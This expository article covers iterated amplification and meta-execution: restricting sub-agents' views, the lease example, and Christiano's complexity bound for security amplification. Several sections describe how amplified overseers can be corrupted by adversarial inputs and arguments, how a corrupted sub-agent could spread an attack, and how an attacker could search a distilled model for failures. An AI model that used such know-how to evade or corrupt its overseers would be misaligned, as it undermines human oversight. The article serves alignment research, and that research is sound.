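# Limiting what sub-agents see so that deployment queries resemble training queries in iterated amplification

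## How an amplified overseer works and where its queries come from

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions too hard for any one person to answer or mark. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers then train the model to produce that answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

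A learning algorithm needs a training signal, a measure of success, before it can improve. A program can supply one for a game of Go, and a person can supply one for image labels. But nobody can look at a proposed economic policy and mark it right or wrong, and waiting years to see how the economy turned out is far too slow for training. Developers tend to fall back on a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues proposed building the signal for such tasks out of smaller judgements that a person can make.

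Iterated amplification now belongs to a wider family of techniques in which AI helps people judge the outputs of AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this "amplified oversight". They want the human's feedback to be as good as if that person understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. The older term, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a very large number of inputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Iterated amplification still appears on lists of such techniques, for instance in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). But Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that most of their Google DeepMind team's effort in this area goes into debate, where two copies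 of a model point out each other's errors to a human judge.

### One round of training

An amplified overseer is a person (or, later, a model) who answers a question with the help of many copies of an assistant model. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X, and they write the combination of H and several copies of X as Amplifyᴴ(X). There are several ways to build an amplified overseer. In the 2018 version, the overseer answers questions by delegating to copies of X, and X is trained by supervised learning to predict the overseer's answers.

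A round starts when the system draws a question Q at random from a distribution D over possible questions. Suppose Q asks which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, an example the paper works through in an appendix. H might first ask what each design would cost in total. A copy of X answers. H reads the answer, asks how useful each design would be to passengers, reads that answer, asks about risks, and so on for a fixed number of sub-questions, k. Then H writes a final answer A, and the system stores Q, every sub-question, every reply, and A as a transcript.

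H and each copy of X are sub-agents. A sub-agent's query is everything it sees when it acts, including any text that comes with the question and any answers it has received so far.

At the end H has to make value judgements, such as how much disruption a cheaper line is worth. No outside score measures how good an answer is, so X can learn this only from how H combines the pieces. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

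People are slow, so H doesn't take part in most of the rounds. Instead, the developers use the stored transcripts to train another model, H′, to predict which sub-question H asks next and what H finally concludes. H′ then answers more questions drawn from D with help from copies of X, and X trains on the resulting pairs of Q and A. These processes run in parallel, so H keeps supplying new transcripts while H′ and X change. Learning to split questions and combine answers should take much less data than learning to solve whole problems. In the paper's toy tasks, where a hand-written algorithm played H, it took tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for learning to solve whole problems.

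At first, X answers at random. H can still answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H gets slightly better at harder ones, and X learns to copy those answers too. If training were perfect and H asked five sub-questions each time, X would first match one H working alone, then a team of six, then 31, then 156. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the process as a sequence of systems, in which one system's combined answers to simple questions serve as approximate answers for training the next system on a hard question.

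The team exists only to produce training data. Once trained, the distilled model X answers Q directly. X never had to reproduce the sub-questions behind A, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will often reach its answers in a quite different way. They see this as a strength, because handling a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than dividing it up. But it also makes a sensible tree of sub-questions weak evidence about how X will handle a question unlike any in its training.

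### Training and deployment distributions

Suppose developers train and test a phone app that names garden plants from photographs, and only one of every 100 pictures they use shows bare winter branches. The app names 98% of leafy plants correctly but only 40% of bare ones, so it scores about 97% in testing. In January, when 60 of every 100 pictures show bare branches, it scores about 63%. The software is unchanged and testing included bare branches, so the score drops only because they now make up a larger share of the pictures.

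The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different queries occur in training and testing. The deployment distribution is the corresponding set for actual use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. The drop in January is a fairly mild case, since the makers could have predicted it by looking separately at their test results for bare branches. But if users began to photograph plastic ferns and the test set had none, the test results would contain no direct evidence about them.

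In iterated amplification, D is the training distribution for X. The deployment distribution is harder to specify because users supply only some of X's queries. H or H′ writes the rest while answering other questions, and the wording of each query depends on the question being answered and the replies so far. X is in use long before its release, because from the first round onward H relies on its answers to sub-questions that were not drawn from D.

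### How the overseer and the distilled model can each fail

An unfamiliar query can cause errors in the overseer, who supplies the training signal, or in the distilled model that imitates the overseer. These two problems have different remedies.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano worries about attacks, which are inputs that reliably make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that convinces the reader to sabotage the group. If one of ten copies of a person lapses by chance, the other nine can probably catch the mistake, but extra copies don't help against an attack because all ten will fall for the same argument if they read it. When an attack succeeds, the training signal itself is bad, so even a perfect imitator would learn the bad behaviour.

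An overseer who works through copies of a model can also end up adopting the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested a form of delegation in which Google's Gemini model split a task into sub-tasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to a human rater. On questions that Gemini got wrong alone, committees of three raters were right 36.2% of the time without its help and 21.8% with it. Their accuracy over all questions rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, so the problem doesn't show up in the total. The comparison doesn't establish cause and effect, and on one dataset Gemini filled in 96% of the sub-tasks, leaving people little to do except review. Still, Jain and colleagues found similar over-reliance in fact-checking when an assistant showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and much less when it showed only search results and evidence.

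The distilled model can fail even if every training answer is right, because training directly pushes it to match the overseer only on questions from D. A commenter under William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* described the two problems as choosing a good target and hitting it. The commenter's example of a miss was evolution, which had genetic fitness as its target and produced humans. The same commenter thought iterated amplification was a real step forward on choosing the target, but was "super-worried" about hitting it.

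 Missing the target looked to this commenter like the likeliest reason that people might one day have to give up on building aligned AI.

Shah and colleagues divide the work the same way. They propose to use amplified oversight to deal with flawed training signals, and "robust training", which widens the range of training inputs, to deal with bad behaviour outside the training distribution. They concede that when a safety argument rests on the incentives in training, it is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet in deployment.

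In iterated amplification the division is less clear, because the overseer contains copies of X. If H asks a question very different from any in D, X may return a wrong answer, H may build on it, and the result goes into X's training data as though it were correct. Ordinary errors compound too. If a final answer needs five correct sub-answers, and X independently gets each one right 98% of the time, all five are right only about 90% of the time.

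### What D has to cover

In listing the simplifications in their experiments, Christiano and colleagues state that for the method to succeed, D must be broad enough to cover both the questions the developers care about and every sub-question that comes up while the amplified overseer answers them. X must also learn to answer the sub-questions, and H will split those in turn, so the condition applies at every level. Any question with a reasonable probability under D should split into questions that also have a reasonable probability under D.

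In one of the toy tasks, a permutation shuffles up to 64 items in a fixed way, and the question is where a given item ends up after k shuffles, for k from 2 to 63. If k is even, H asks where the item ends up after k/2 shuffles, then asks where another k/2 shuffles would take it from there. If k is odd, H rounds the half down and adds one more shuffle at the end. A question about 50 shuffles therefore leads to questions about 25, then 12, then 6, then 3, and H can look up the effect of a single shuffle directly.

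The number of shuffles, k, was sampled by first choosing one of five size bands (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) with equal probability, then picking k within that band. The chain from 50 down to 3 passes through each band exactly once. If every k had been equally likely, more than half of the questions would have concerned 32 shuffles or more, and only about 3% would have concerned 2 or 3, on which all the longer ones depend.

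They could arrange this because they had written the decomposition and knew every sub-question in advance. Nobody has such a list when a human H decomposes open-ended questions. Four levels of splitting, five ways each, turn one question into 780 sub-questions, and any of them might be unlike the questions X was trained on. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a realistic project might start from some distribution D₀ of questions with intrinsic interest, and they make the system designer responsible for constructing a suitable D from it, but they don't explain how. One obvious approach is to add the sub-questions H asks to D, but what H asks depends on X's replies, and X keeps changing. H′ has the same problem with its inputs, so the developers have to keep updating it. Making D broader also has a drawback, because D determines how X allocates its limited capacity.

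Restricting what sub-agents see limits the kinds of query they can receive, so D has less to cover. Christiano suggests breaking every query into pieces so simple that people can check beforehand how a sub-agent handles them. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders explained that this is attractive because a guarantee that the system never deliberately works against its users would need to hold only for a finite core of queries.

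## How each sub-agent's view is restricted

In the transit example, H read the whole question and the full text of every reply. A restricted view is any rule that lets each sub-agent read only a small input. Christiano has also proposed a strict version, meta-execution, in which sub-agents can together answer a question that none of them has read in full.

### Messages, pointers and operations

Sub-agents in meta-execution communicate through messages, which are pieces of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to sub-agents. A sub-agent can pass on a pointer without reading what the pointer refers to.

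The messages behind those pointers can contain pointers of their own, so a single line can refer to something very large. The non-profit Ought ran a project on splitting up human reasoning, and its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a book shown as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Ought explained in a 2018 talk that without pointers, nobody could ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the question would have to include the novel.

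At the start, a sub-agent sees one message. In Christiano's description, the very first sub-agent sees something like "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where each colour is a pointer. It can read those words but knows nothing yet about the state or the input. It then has four operations to choose from:

- It can follow a pointer and read the message behind it. Any pointers in that message stay closed.
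- It can spawn a new sub-agent, which gives it a pointer to the newcomer.
- It can send a message to a sub-agent and read the reply. The message can include pointers that the sender has never opened.
- It can reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own part in the work.

A sub-agent keeps working until it replies. The first sub-agent's reply determines what the whole system does, and even that reply may contain unopened pointers. The system therefore reads it through more small questions, such as what its first character is, and then what number encodes that character. Everything can be reduced to yes-or-no questions, such as whether that number is zero and whether it is even.

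Messages never change. If a sub-agent sends "sort the list [purple]", it gets back a reply such as "the sorted version is [black]", and [purple] still points to the unsorted list. Sub-agents don't change either. When one answers a question, the system keeps both the original, which has no record of the question, and a new version that does, and other sub-agents can send messages to either. This rule suits a restricted view because a sub-agent that could edit shared text would have to know who else was relying on that text, which it can't see. With fixed messages, a sub-agent only has to return whatever is most helpful to the one that asked.

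Nobody can save a copy of a person in the middle of a task. When people play the sub-agents, Ought suggests giving successive steps to different workers and keeping everything they need in the written workspace, so any thoughts a worker doesn't write down are lost.

Each sub-agent also has a limited budget of operations. The first might start with 10⁹, and opening or sending a message uses one. The sender of a question must give the recipient part of its own budget, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. A sub-agent that runs out must reply at once, although it may reply by asking for more.

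### One question from root to leaf

Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease with 64 clauses allows a dog. The system stores the lease as a tree, in which the whole document points to its two halves, each half to its two quarters, and so on down to single clauses. Only clause 23 is about animals: "No dogs or other animals without the landlord's written consent."

The root sub-agent reads the tenant's question, which contains a pointer to the lease. Without opening the pointer, it asks a new sub-agent, "Which clauses in [lease] are about animals?" That sub-agent opens the pointer, sees only that the lease has two halves, and asks two more sub-agents the same question about one half each. This continues until 64 sub-agents have each opened one clause. The sub-agents pass pointers to any clauses about animals back up to the root, which receives one pointer and sends it, unopened, to a last sub-agent.

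| Sub-agent | What it reads | What it passes on unread | What it replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (1) | "Does [lease] allow the tenant to keep a dog?" and two replies | The lease, then clause 23 | "Only with the landlord's written consent" |
| Splitter (63) | "Which clauses in [part] are about animals?", a line saying that the part consists of [first half] and [second half], and two replies | Both halves and any clauses found | "None" or a pointer to a clause |
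| Checker (64) | The same question and the text of one clause | Nothing | "None" or a pointer to that clause |
| Interpreter (1) | "Does [clause] allow a dog?" and the text of clause 23 | Nothing | "Only with the landlord's written consent" |

The task takes 129 sub-agents and 256 operations. The root sees none of the lease's text, and the checkers receive no information about whether anyone has a dog.

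All 63 splitters begin with the same query, apart from what is behind the pointer. Once the replies come in, 57 of them have received "none" twice and the other six have received one pointer and one "none". A lease of 6,400 clauses would need about a hundred times as many splitters, but each would still read the same few lines. To save work, Ought's system can store an action that a person chose without opening a pointer and reuse it for everything that could have been behind that pointer. Because the queries are so similar, a long or peculiar lease in deployment can also produce splitter queries that the developers have already seen in testing.

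The checkers and the interpreter don't have this protection, because they read the landlord's own words. Meta-execution can put those words behind pointers too. In Ought's illustration, the task is a pointer to a question that starts with one word and continues with others. Each word is a pointer to its first letter and the letters after it, and a sub-agent opens only the pointers it needs. Christiano imagines representing each word by a sub-agent that has read it and can answer questions about it. Other sub-agents would work out how the words fit together, treating a sentence as an assertion that [x] has the property [y], without reading it from start to finish.

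### Protection against attacks

Reading a lease this way is very laborious. Christiano proposed meta-execution to make a group of sub-agents both more capable and harder to attack than any one of its members. The tight limit on what each sub-agent may read is meant to make attacks harder, since a sub-agent can't be misled by an argument it doesn't see.

Christiano gives the hypothetical case of a sub-agent that fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the phrase arrives in a user's question, the sub-agents can process it word by word, so none of them has to read all three words together. This works even if nobody knows that the phrase is dangerous. An attacker might still get the sub-agents to write the phrase to one another while reasoning. Christiano answers that they can vary their wording at random, which should make any particular unusual phrase hard to force.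 He later concluded that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders explains that a single failure could matter so much because a corrupted sub-agent can try to pass the attack on to others in its messages. Using more copies makes it more likely that at least one will be corrupted.

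The restriction is therefore meant to provide security by keeping deployment queries similar to those in training and testing. If every query in use belongs to a set the developers have already examined, an attacker has nothing new to show a sub-agent. This similarity should also help prevent ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar queries, but that was not the original reason for keeping the inputs so small.

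### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders noticed that people discussing iterated amplification had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input. They can read as much of the input as they have time for, so they could read the lease itself. They can also read the results of any sub-task they delegate and accept any request in ordinary language. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful.

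A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set. The limit covers both the original query and the results of sub-queries, so a sub-agent can't get around it by asking for a long answer and reading that. It can still pass information to other copies of itself without reading it.

Saunders thinks the two overseers are easy to confuse. Someone might find iterated amplification plausible because they picture the first, then count Christiano's optimism as further support, even though it mostly concerns the second. Realizing this made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach, because the developers would have to learn how to split tasks into tiny pieces before they could start.

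Ought also used the term "low-bandwidth" in its 2018 talk, but more loosely, for questions and answers of a sentence or two. It expected such short messages to make automation easier and to reduce one class of security problems, but suspected that the right limit was at least slightly higher than in the talk's examples.

### How small the input set would have to be

Christiano said that he would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries not containing an attack, and fairly unsafe with a number like 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would start to turn up. These are guesses about a thoughtful person who has been briefed on the known dangers, and he was thinking of queries drawn at random from a distribution of ordinary ones. Saunders treats the two numbers as sizes for the set of permitted inputs and converts them into more familiar units:

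| Type of input | Amount that gives about 10⁸ possibilities | Amount that gives about 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

Typical English allows more words because each word narrows down the next. Saunders's figures imply about 2.6 bits of information per word, equivalent to choosing each word from six equally likely candidates. That is a generous assumption, and an attacker has no reason to write typical English. If words can appear in any order, a 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, well past the number that worried Christiano.

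Clause 23 of the lease is ten words long. Even on the generous count, a checker who reads it uses up the whole allowance for 10⁸ inputs before reading the question. The splitters would fit well within the allowance if the system offered them a fixed menu of questions, but the system would have to put both the tenant's question and the clauses behind pointers.

### Why a lookup table could replace the person

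If the set of inputs is finite, the developers could in principle show each one to a person and record the person's action in a table. The system could then look up the action instead of asking the person. This works only if the person responds to each query without remembering earlier ones. Ought builds this assumption into its system by treating a human worker as a fixed, memoryless rule that turns what the worker sees into an action.

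Whether anyone could do this depends on the size of the set. Writing a table with 10⁸ rows would be a huge but imaginable project. With 10³⁰ rows, a machine that had written a billion rows every second since the Big Bang would have finished less than a thousandth of the table.

Saunders uses the table as a test of what the method can achieve. Anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it, because the two would behave identically. A person's common sense can help only with what they are allowed to see, though it may make them look more capable than a table. For example, a person can spot a misspelt word and answer the intended question, but the table could do the same if its makers included a row for the misspelling.

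In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai asked whether people working on small inputs would be anything more than "human transistors", in which case the developers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano replied that such people can still express much more than hand-written code. He put more weight on another advantage, that iterated amplification could train a model to quickly approximate an algorithm that is correct but hopelessly slow.

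The table also makes the security argument easier to follow. If the developers could inspect every row, they would know everything a sub-agent could do. They would still have to show that good rows combine into good behaviour by the whole group, a separate problem that Christiano regards as open.

### Small input sets, short inputs and hidden context

A restriction on a sub-agent's view can be much weaker than the one Christiano had in mind. The strongest version allows only a small, fixed set of inputs. A cap on length is weaker because the sub-agent can still read any text that fits. A rule about which parts of the context a sub-agent may read does not by itself limit how much those parts contain.

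A small input set can include long inputs. Christiano describes his restricted overseer as able to respond only to the billion most common queries, and a standard contract that thousands of people sign might be more common than a short string of random letters. Length matters mainly because long texts tend to be rare.

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) built a system that answers questions about long documents with many copies of a small model, each limited to 8,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write). The instructions tell every copy how long the document is and how much room it has. A copy can read a chosen range of the document, or write a task for a fresh copy and get back that copy's final answer. If the instructions, the task, the text it reads and everything it writes exceed 8,000 tokens in total, the run ends.

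Some of this closely resembles meta-execution. A copy can tell another to search tokens 40,000 to 80,000 without reading them itself, so the position numbers work like pointers. For tasks such as counting, where order doesn't matter, Sandlund trained the model to keep halving the document, much like the splitters for the lease. But the copies that read the text see it in its original wording, thousands of tokens at a time.

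Qwen, the developer of the underlying model, lists a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 8,000 tokens. Even two tokens allow more than 10⁸ possible inputs, and six allow more than 10³⁰. Nearly all of the 8,000-token inputs would be gibberish, but if 8,000 tokens hold about 6,000 words of typical English, Saunders's conversion still gives more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possibilities after the gibberish is excluded.

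In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) precisely define what a model may read, using an observation function. This function takes everything the system has written so far and returns the part the model sees before it writes the next token. Applying the function to its own output must change nothing. If the function returns the whole text, the result is an ordinary language model that reads all its previous work. Other functions return only the most recent text or only passages that a search has found.

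The function of most interest shows the model only the sub-problem it is working on. In one example, the system doubles 2, squares the result and then adds 1, keeping only the last digit each time. The model works on each sub-problem in a separate text and returns only the answer to the text the sub-problem came from. While it works on the square, it can see that doubling 2 gave 4, but not that the next step is to add 1. It then returns 6 without any of the working. This doesn't limit the length of the sub-problem itself, which could be a hundred pages.

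The system in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) comes closer to Christiano's pointers. It stores the user's text as a named variable in a programming session and at first gives the main model only the text's length, a short opening extract and instructions for accessing the rest. The main model then writes code that splits the text into pieces and sends them to other model calls. It can handle a document by name, much as the root handled the lease. But it can also print passages and read them, limited only by how much it can see at once, and the other calls read their pieces in full.

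Zhang and colleagues and Sandlund both wanted to process texts longer than a model can take in at once. Neither needed a set of inputs small enough to check, so a small context window doesn't by itself amount to low-bandwidth oversight. An attack of several thousand words would fit in one sub-agent's 8,000-token window, and testing couldn't cover every other input that might fit. Any claim that such a sub-agent will see only familiar queries in deployment therefore has to rest on how probable different queries are.

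## Why smaller queries should be more typical

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to show that when a sub-agent splits a query, the pieces tend to be more ordinary than the original. If so, enough splitting will turn even a very strange query into familiar ones that the developers can test in advance.

Christiano supposes that queries have a measurable complexity. A group answers a complex query by splitting it into simpler pieces, then splitting those, until it reaches a level k₀ at which queries are too simple to split. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single person. If kᴬ is higher than k₀, the group can split anything complex enough to contain an attack before anyone reads it, so every piece a member reads is safe. Corrupting the group would then take a more complex attack than corrupting one person. Christiano hopes to repeat the process,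 building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack is left.

Meta-execution is his procedure for splitting queries. He still needs to define complexity and give a reason to think that splitting reduces it. The simplest queries must also be safe, and a group of cooperative members must be cooperative as a whole, but those are separate problems.

### A distribution of ordinary queries

Christiano measures complexity by rarity. He imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He thinks of all the strategies he could use, apart from actively evil ones, and chooses one of them at random. For example, he might produce a random string of characters 5% of the time and ask about an event in his own life 2% of the time. Another 15% of the time he might arrange all possible questions in a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch. He would do "something else" the other 80% of the time.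 (The shares add up to 102%, so they are clearly only illustrative.)

Christiano calls the overall distribution of queries μ, and μ(Q) is the probability of drawing the query Q. The argument depends on one strategy for drawing queries, which he assumes he uses half the time. He draws a query from μ, considers how a group would answer it, and picks at random one of the queries that come up along the way.

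Since the rule refers to itself, a draw can come from any depth. Half of all draws come directly from the other strategies, a quarter are sub-queries of those, an eighth are sub-queries of sub-queries, and so on. The checkers in the lease example were seven levels below the root, and only one draw in 256 comes from that level.

The complexity of a query is k(Q) = −log μ(Q). With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the query's probability. A query that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion draws has about 30. Christiano guesses that 10⁸ queries is fairly safe and 10³⁰ is fairly unsafe. These correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so he is guessing that kᴬ lies between them.

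### The complexity of a whole distribution

Christiano defines the complexity of a query distribution η as the maximum of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)) over all queries Q. When μ is the training distribution and η is the deployment distribution, η(Q)/μ(Q) is the density ratio, whose maximum also limits how much more often a system can fail in deployment than in testing.

In the plant app's test set, one picture in 100 showed bare branches, compared with 60 in 100 in January. The density ratio for bare branches is therefore 60, and its logarithm is about 5.9 bits. Leafy plants became less common, so their ratio is below 1 and doesn't affect the maximum. If η always produced the same query Q, η(Q) would be 1 and the formula would reduce to −log μ(Q), so the two definitions agree in that case.

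Christiano informally describes this as the logarithm of the number of samples from μ needed to get one sample from η. Suppose the app's makers want a set of pictures that looks like January, but they have only the original ones. They can keep every picture of bare branches and throw away nearly all of the leafy ones, going through an average of 60 pictures for each one they keep.

Taking the maximum makes the measure very sensitive to rare cases. If one January picture in a thousand shows a plastic fern and the test set had none, the density ratio for plastic ferns is infinite, and so is the complexity of the whole distribution. Christiano suggests that a smoothed version might be more useful. It uses the lowest complexity of any distribution within a total variation distance ε of η. (Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any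 event.) With ε = 0.001, the makers may count the plastic ferns as leafy plants, and the complexity returns to 5.9 bits.

Smoothing is harder to justify when the ignored cases might be attacks. Answering the tenant's question took 129 sub-agents. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving an ignored query, about one lease in eight would produce at least one such query.

### Sub-queries with many possible parents

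Suppose a sub-agent working on a query Q asks a sub-query Q′. Christiano argues that Q′ is simpler than Q because other queries could also have led to Q′. In his example, a sub-agent could ask "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to some event, while answering either "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?"

Call these possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each leads to N sub-queries. To draw Q′ by way of Q₁, Christiano has to use the sub-query strategy (probability 1/2), draw Q₁ as the starting query (probability μ(Q₁)) and then pick Q′ from the N sub-queries (probability 1/N). Multiplying these together gives μ(Q₁)/2N. Every other parent contributes in the same way, so

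μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over all the possible parents. This is only a lower bound because the other strategies might produce Q′ as well.

The bound guarantees that Q′ is more probable than Q₁ if Q₁ accounts for less than 1/2N of the parents' total probability. Q₁'s share of that total is also the chance that a guess of Q₁ as the parent would be right, if you knew only that Q′ arose as a sub-query. So the argument works only if nobody could reliably guess the parent from the sub-query.

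If N is 16, then 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so the sub-query Q′ must discard about 5 bits of information about the original. This means that someone who sees Q′ would still need about five yes-or-no answers to work out which parent it came from. The requirement grows slowly with N. The splitters in the lease example asked only two sub-queries each, so each sub-query would have to discard 2 bits. If a sub-agent asked 100, each would have to discard nearly 8.

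Restricting what sub-agents see makes it hard to avoid discarding information. If 10³⁰ possible parents each ask 16 sub-queries, but the system permits only 10⁸ different sub-queries, the average sub-query has more than 10²³ possible parents. This average counts every parent equally, regardless of its probability, so a sub-query with a huge number of possible parents could still be rare if all of them are extremely rare.

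### Two worked cases

Suppose 1,000 different queries, each with probability 10⁻⁹, can all lead to the same sub-query, and each produces 16 sub-queries in total. For example, tenants' questions about dogs, parrots and goats might all lead to "Which clauses in [lease] are about animals?" Together the parent queries have a probability of 10⁻⁶. Dividing by 32 gives about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the sub-query is at least 31 times as probable as any one of its parents.

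If the developers tested 10⁸ random queries from μ, they would have about a 10% chance of including any particular parent but at least a 96% chance of including the sub-query.

Suppose one tenant mentions that the dog is a retired greyhound called Admiral Biscuit, and the root copies this into the sub-query. The sub-query then has only one parent, so the bound falls to 10⁻⁹/32, or about 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound no longer gives any reason to think that the sub-query is more common than its parent, though it isn't necessarily rarer, since μ might produce it in some other way. The root could have avoided the problem by leaving out the detail about the greyhound, which doesn't affect which clauses are about animals.

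In the following table, each parent has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and therefore a complexity of 29.9 bits, and asks 16 sub-queries:

| Number of possible parents | Minimum probability of the sub-query | Maximum complexity of the sub-query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 34.9 bits |
| 32 | 10⁻⁹ | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 24.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.0 bits |

Christiano thinks the real situation is better than the bound suggests. One reason is that the system's queries come from a distribution, and a more varied distribution makes the effective set of parents larger. Another is that a much simpler query may be common in its own right. Someone picking questions at random is more likely to think of "is 14 even?" than of the tax problem that led to it.

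### Why the simplification has to continue

A single good split isn't enough. Suppose a user's query has a complexity of 100 bits and the developers want to get down to 27. If each split produces 16 sub-queries, being one of the 16 adds 5 bits to the bound on a sub-query's complexity, so the bound falls only if the sub-query discards more than 5 bits about its parent. If every sub-query discards 10 bits, the complexity falls by at least 5 bits per level, so 15 levels are enough, but a full tree of that depth has more than 10¹⁸ queries at the bottom. If every sub-query discards 20 bits, 5 levels are enough and the bottom has about a million queries. If each discards only 4 bits, the bound rises by a bit at every level, so splitting further doesn't help.

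Iterated amplification never has to run the whole tree, because X answers sub-queries directly, but the argument still has to hold at every level.

Counting queries is another way to understand the requirement. Take 1,000 equally likely queries that ask 16 sub-queries each, or 16,000 in total. For the average sub-query to have more than 32 parents, there must be fewer than 500 different sub-queries. For any N, the number of different queries has to fall by more than half at each level. Sub-agents working on different problems must therefore repeatedly ask the same questions. If 1,000 questions about medieval property law lead to 16,000 different questions about individual deeds, the sub-queries are less typical than the original queries.

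Queries don't have to keep getting simpler. In the lease example, each splitter asks the same question it received. This is fine if the question is already common enough for the developers to have tested it thoroughly.

The derivation applies to sub-queries on their way down the tree, but not to the replies that come back. A sub-agent's query includes its original question and every answer it has received so far, so each reply can only add information. Two replies, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 sentences, would add about 20 bits. The splitters avoid most of this increase because the only replies they receive are "none" or pointers.

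### Rare details at the bottom of the tree

Some sub-agent eventually has to read what the user supplied. If thousands of leases contain the same clause about animals, a sub-agent that checks the clause gets a query that could have come from any of thousands of parent queries. But if a landlord wrote the clause for one tenant, the bound shows no gain unless other sub-agents split the clause further.

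Even a unique input can be split into pieces small enough that each one is common. A ten-digit account number is one of 10¹⁰ possibilities, or about 33 bits if they are all equally likely. A sub-agent that reads one digit sees one of ten possibilities, or about 3.3 bits.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes a similar game that Christiano tried with images. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support the claim about the ears by saying two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He thought this strongly suggested that amplification could classify images by working back up the same tree of claims.

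If he is right, sub-agents can handle a photograph unlike any other by reading ordinary pixels. But three informal rounds are not much evidence, and the claims in the middle of the tree would have to be ordinary too. The debaters also have an advantage over an amplified overseer with a restricted view, because they can see the whole picture and choose which path to follow, while the overseer has to work out which pixels matter.

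### Applying the argument to real training data

μ is a thought experiment about how one person would choose questions, and nobody trains a model on it. A query that is common under μ could be absent from D, the distribution that X trains on.

However, the derivation requires only that half of μ's draws be sub-queries of other draws. Developers could give D the same property. Half the time, they would draw a question from D₀, the initial distribution of questions of intrinsic interest. Otherwise, they would draw a question from D, have the amplified overseer answer it, and keep one of the sub-queries at random. The bound would then apply to D itself. This would be one way to construct the broad D that iterated amplification needs.

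The bound would hold exactly only if the overseer always split questions the same way. But the way the overseer splits them shifts as X changes, so sub-queries common early in training may be poor predictors of later ones. Christiano and colleagues found that training stayed stable despite the changing training signal, but only in toy tasks where no human chose the sub-questions.

### Attackers who choose the top-level query

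An attacker doesn't draw queries from μ and can send the system a very rare one. If that query leads to the same sub-queries as ordinary questions do, those questions already make the sub-queries common, however strange the original was. So the attacker needs a query whose strange parts still appear in its sub-queries. The attacker can also send the same query every time, which removes the variety that Christiano expected to make the real situation better than the bound.

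Christiano considered an extreme attack in which a bad argument convinces the sub-agents who evaluate it. An outline of their evaluation then convinces other sub-agents, who see only the outline. An outline of that second evaluation is convincing too, and so on. Further splitting could never make attacking the system harder than finding this argument. Christiano had great difficulty thinking of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed every check would really be bad.

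A more basic difficulty is that k measures how long it would take to come across a query by chance. Someone drawing from μ would need about 10¹⁸ attempts, on average, to find a particular attack with a complexity of 60 bits. But an attacker who had a copy of the distilled model could search for inputs that make it misbehave, and might need far fewer attempts. They could then reuse any they found. A high kᴬ therefore protects much better against accidents than against a deliberate search.

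### Expander graphs and later formal work

Christiano wrote that there was no way this could be the right definition of complexity, and that he expected people to find a better one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that makes the graph linking sub-questions to questions a "small set expander".

In this graph, each point is a query, and lines connect each sub-question to the questions that could lead to it. In a small-set expander, every small group of points has many neighbours outside the group, so any small group of sub-questions would have a much larger group of possible parent questions.

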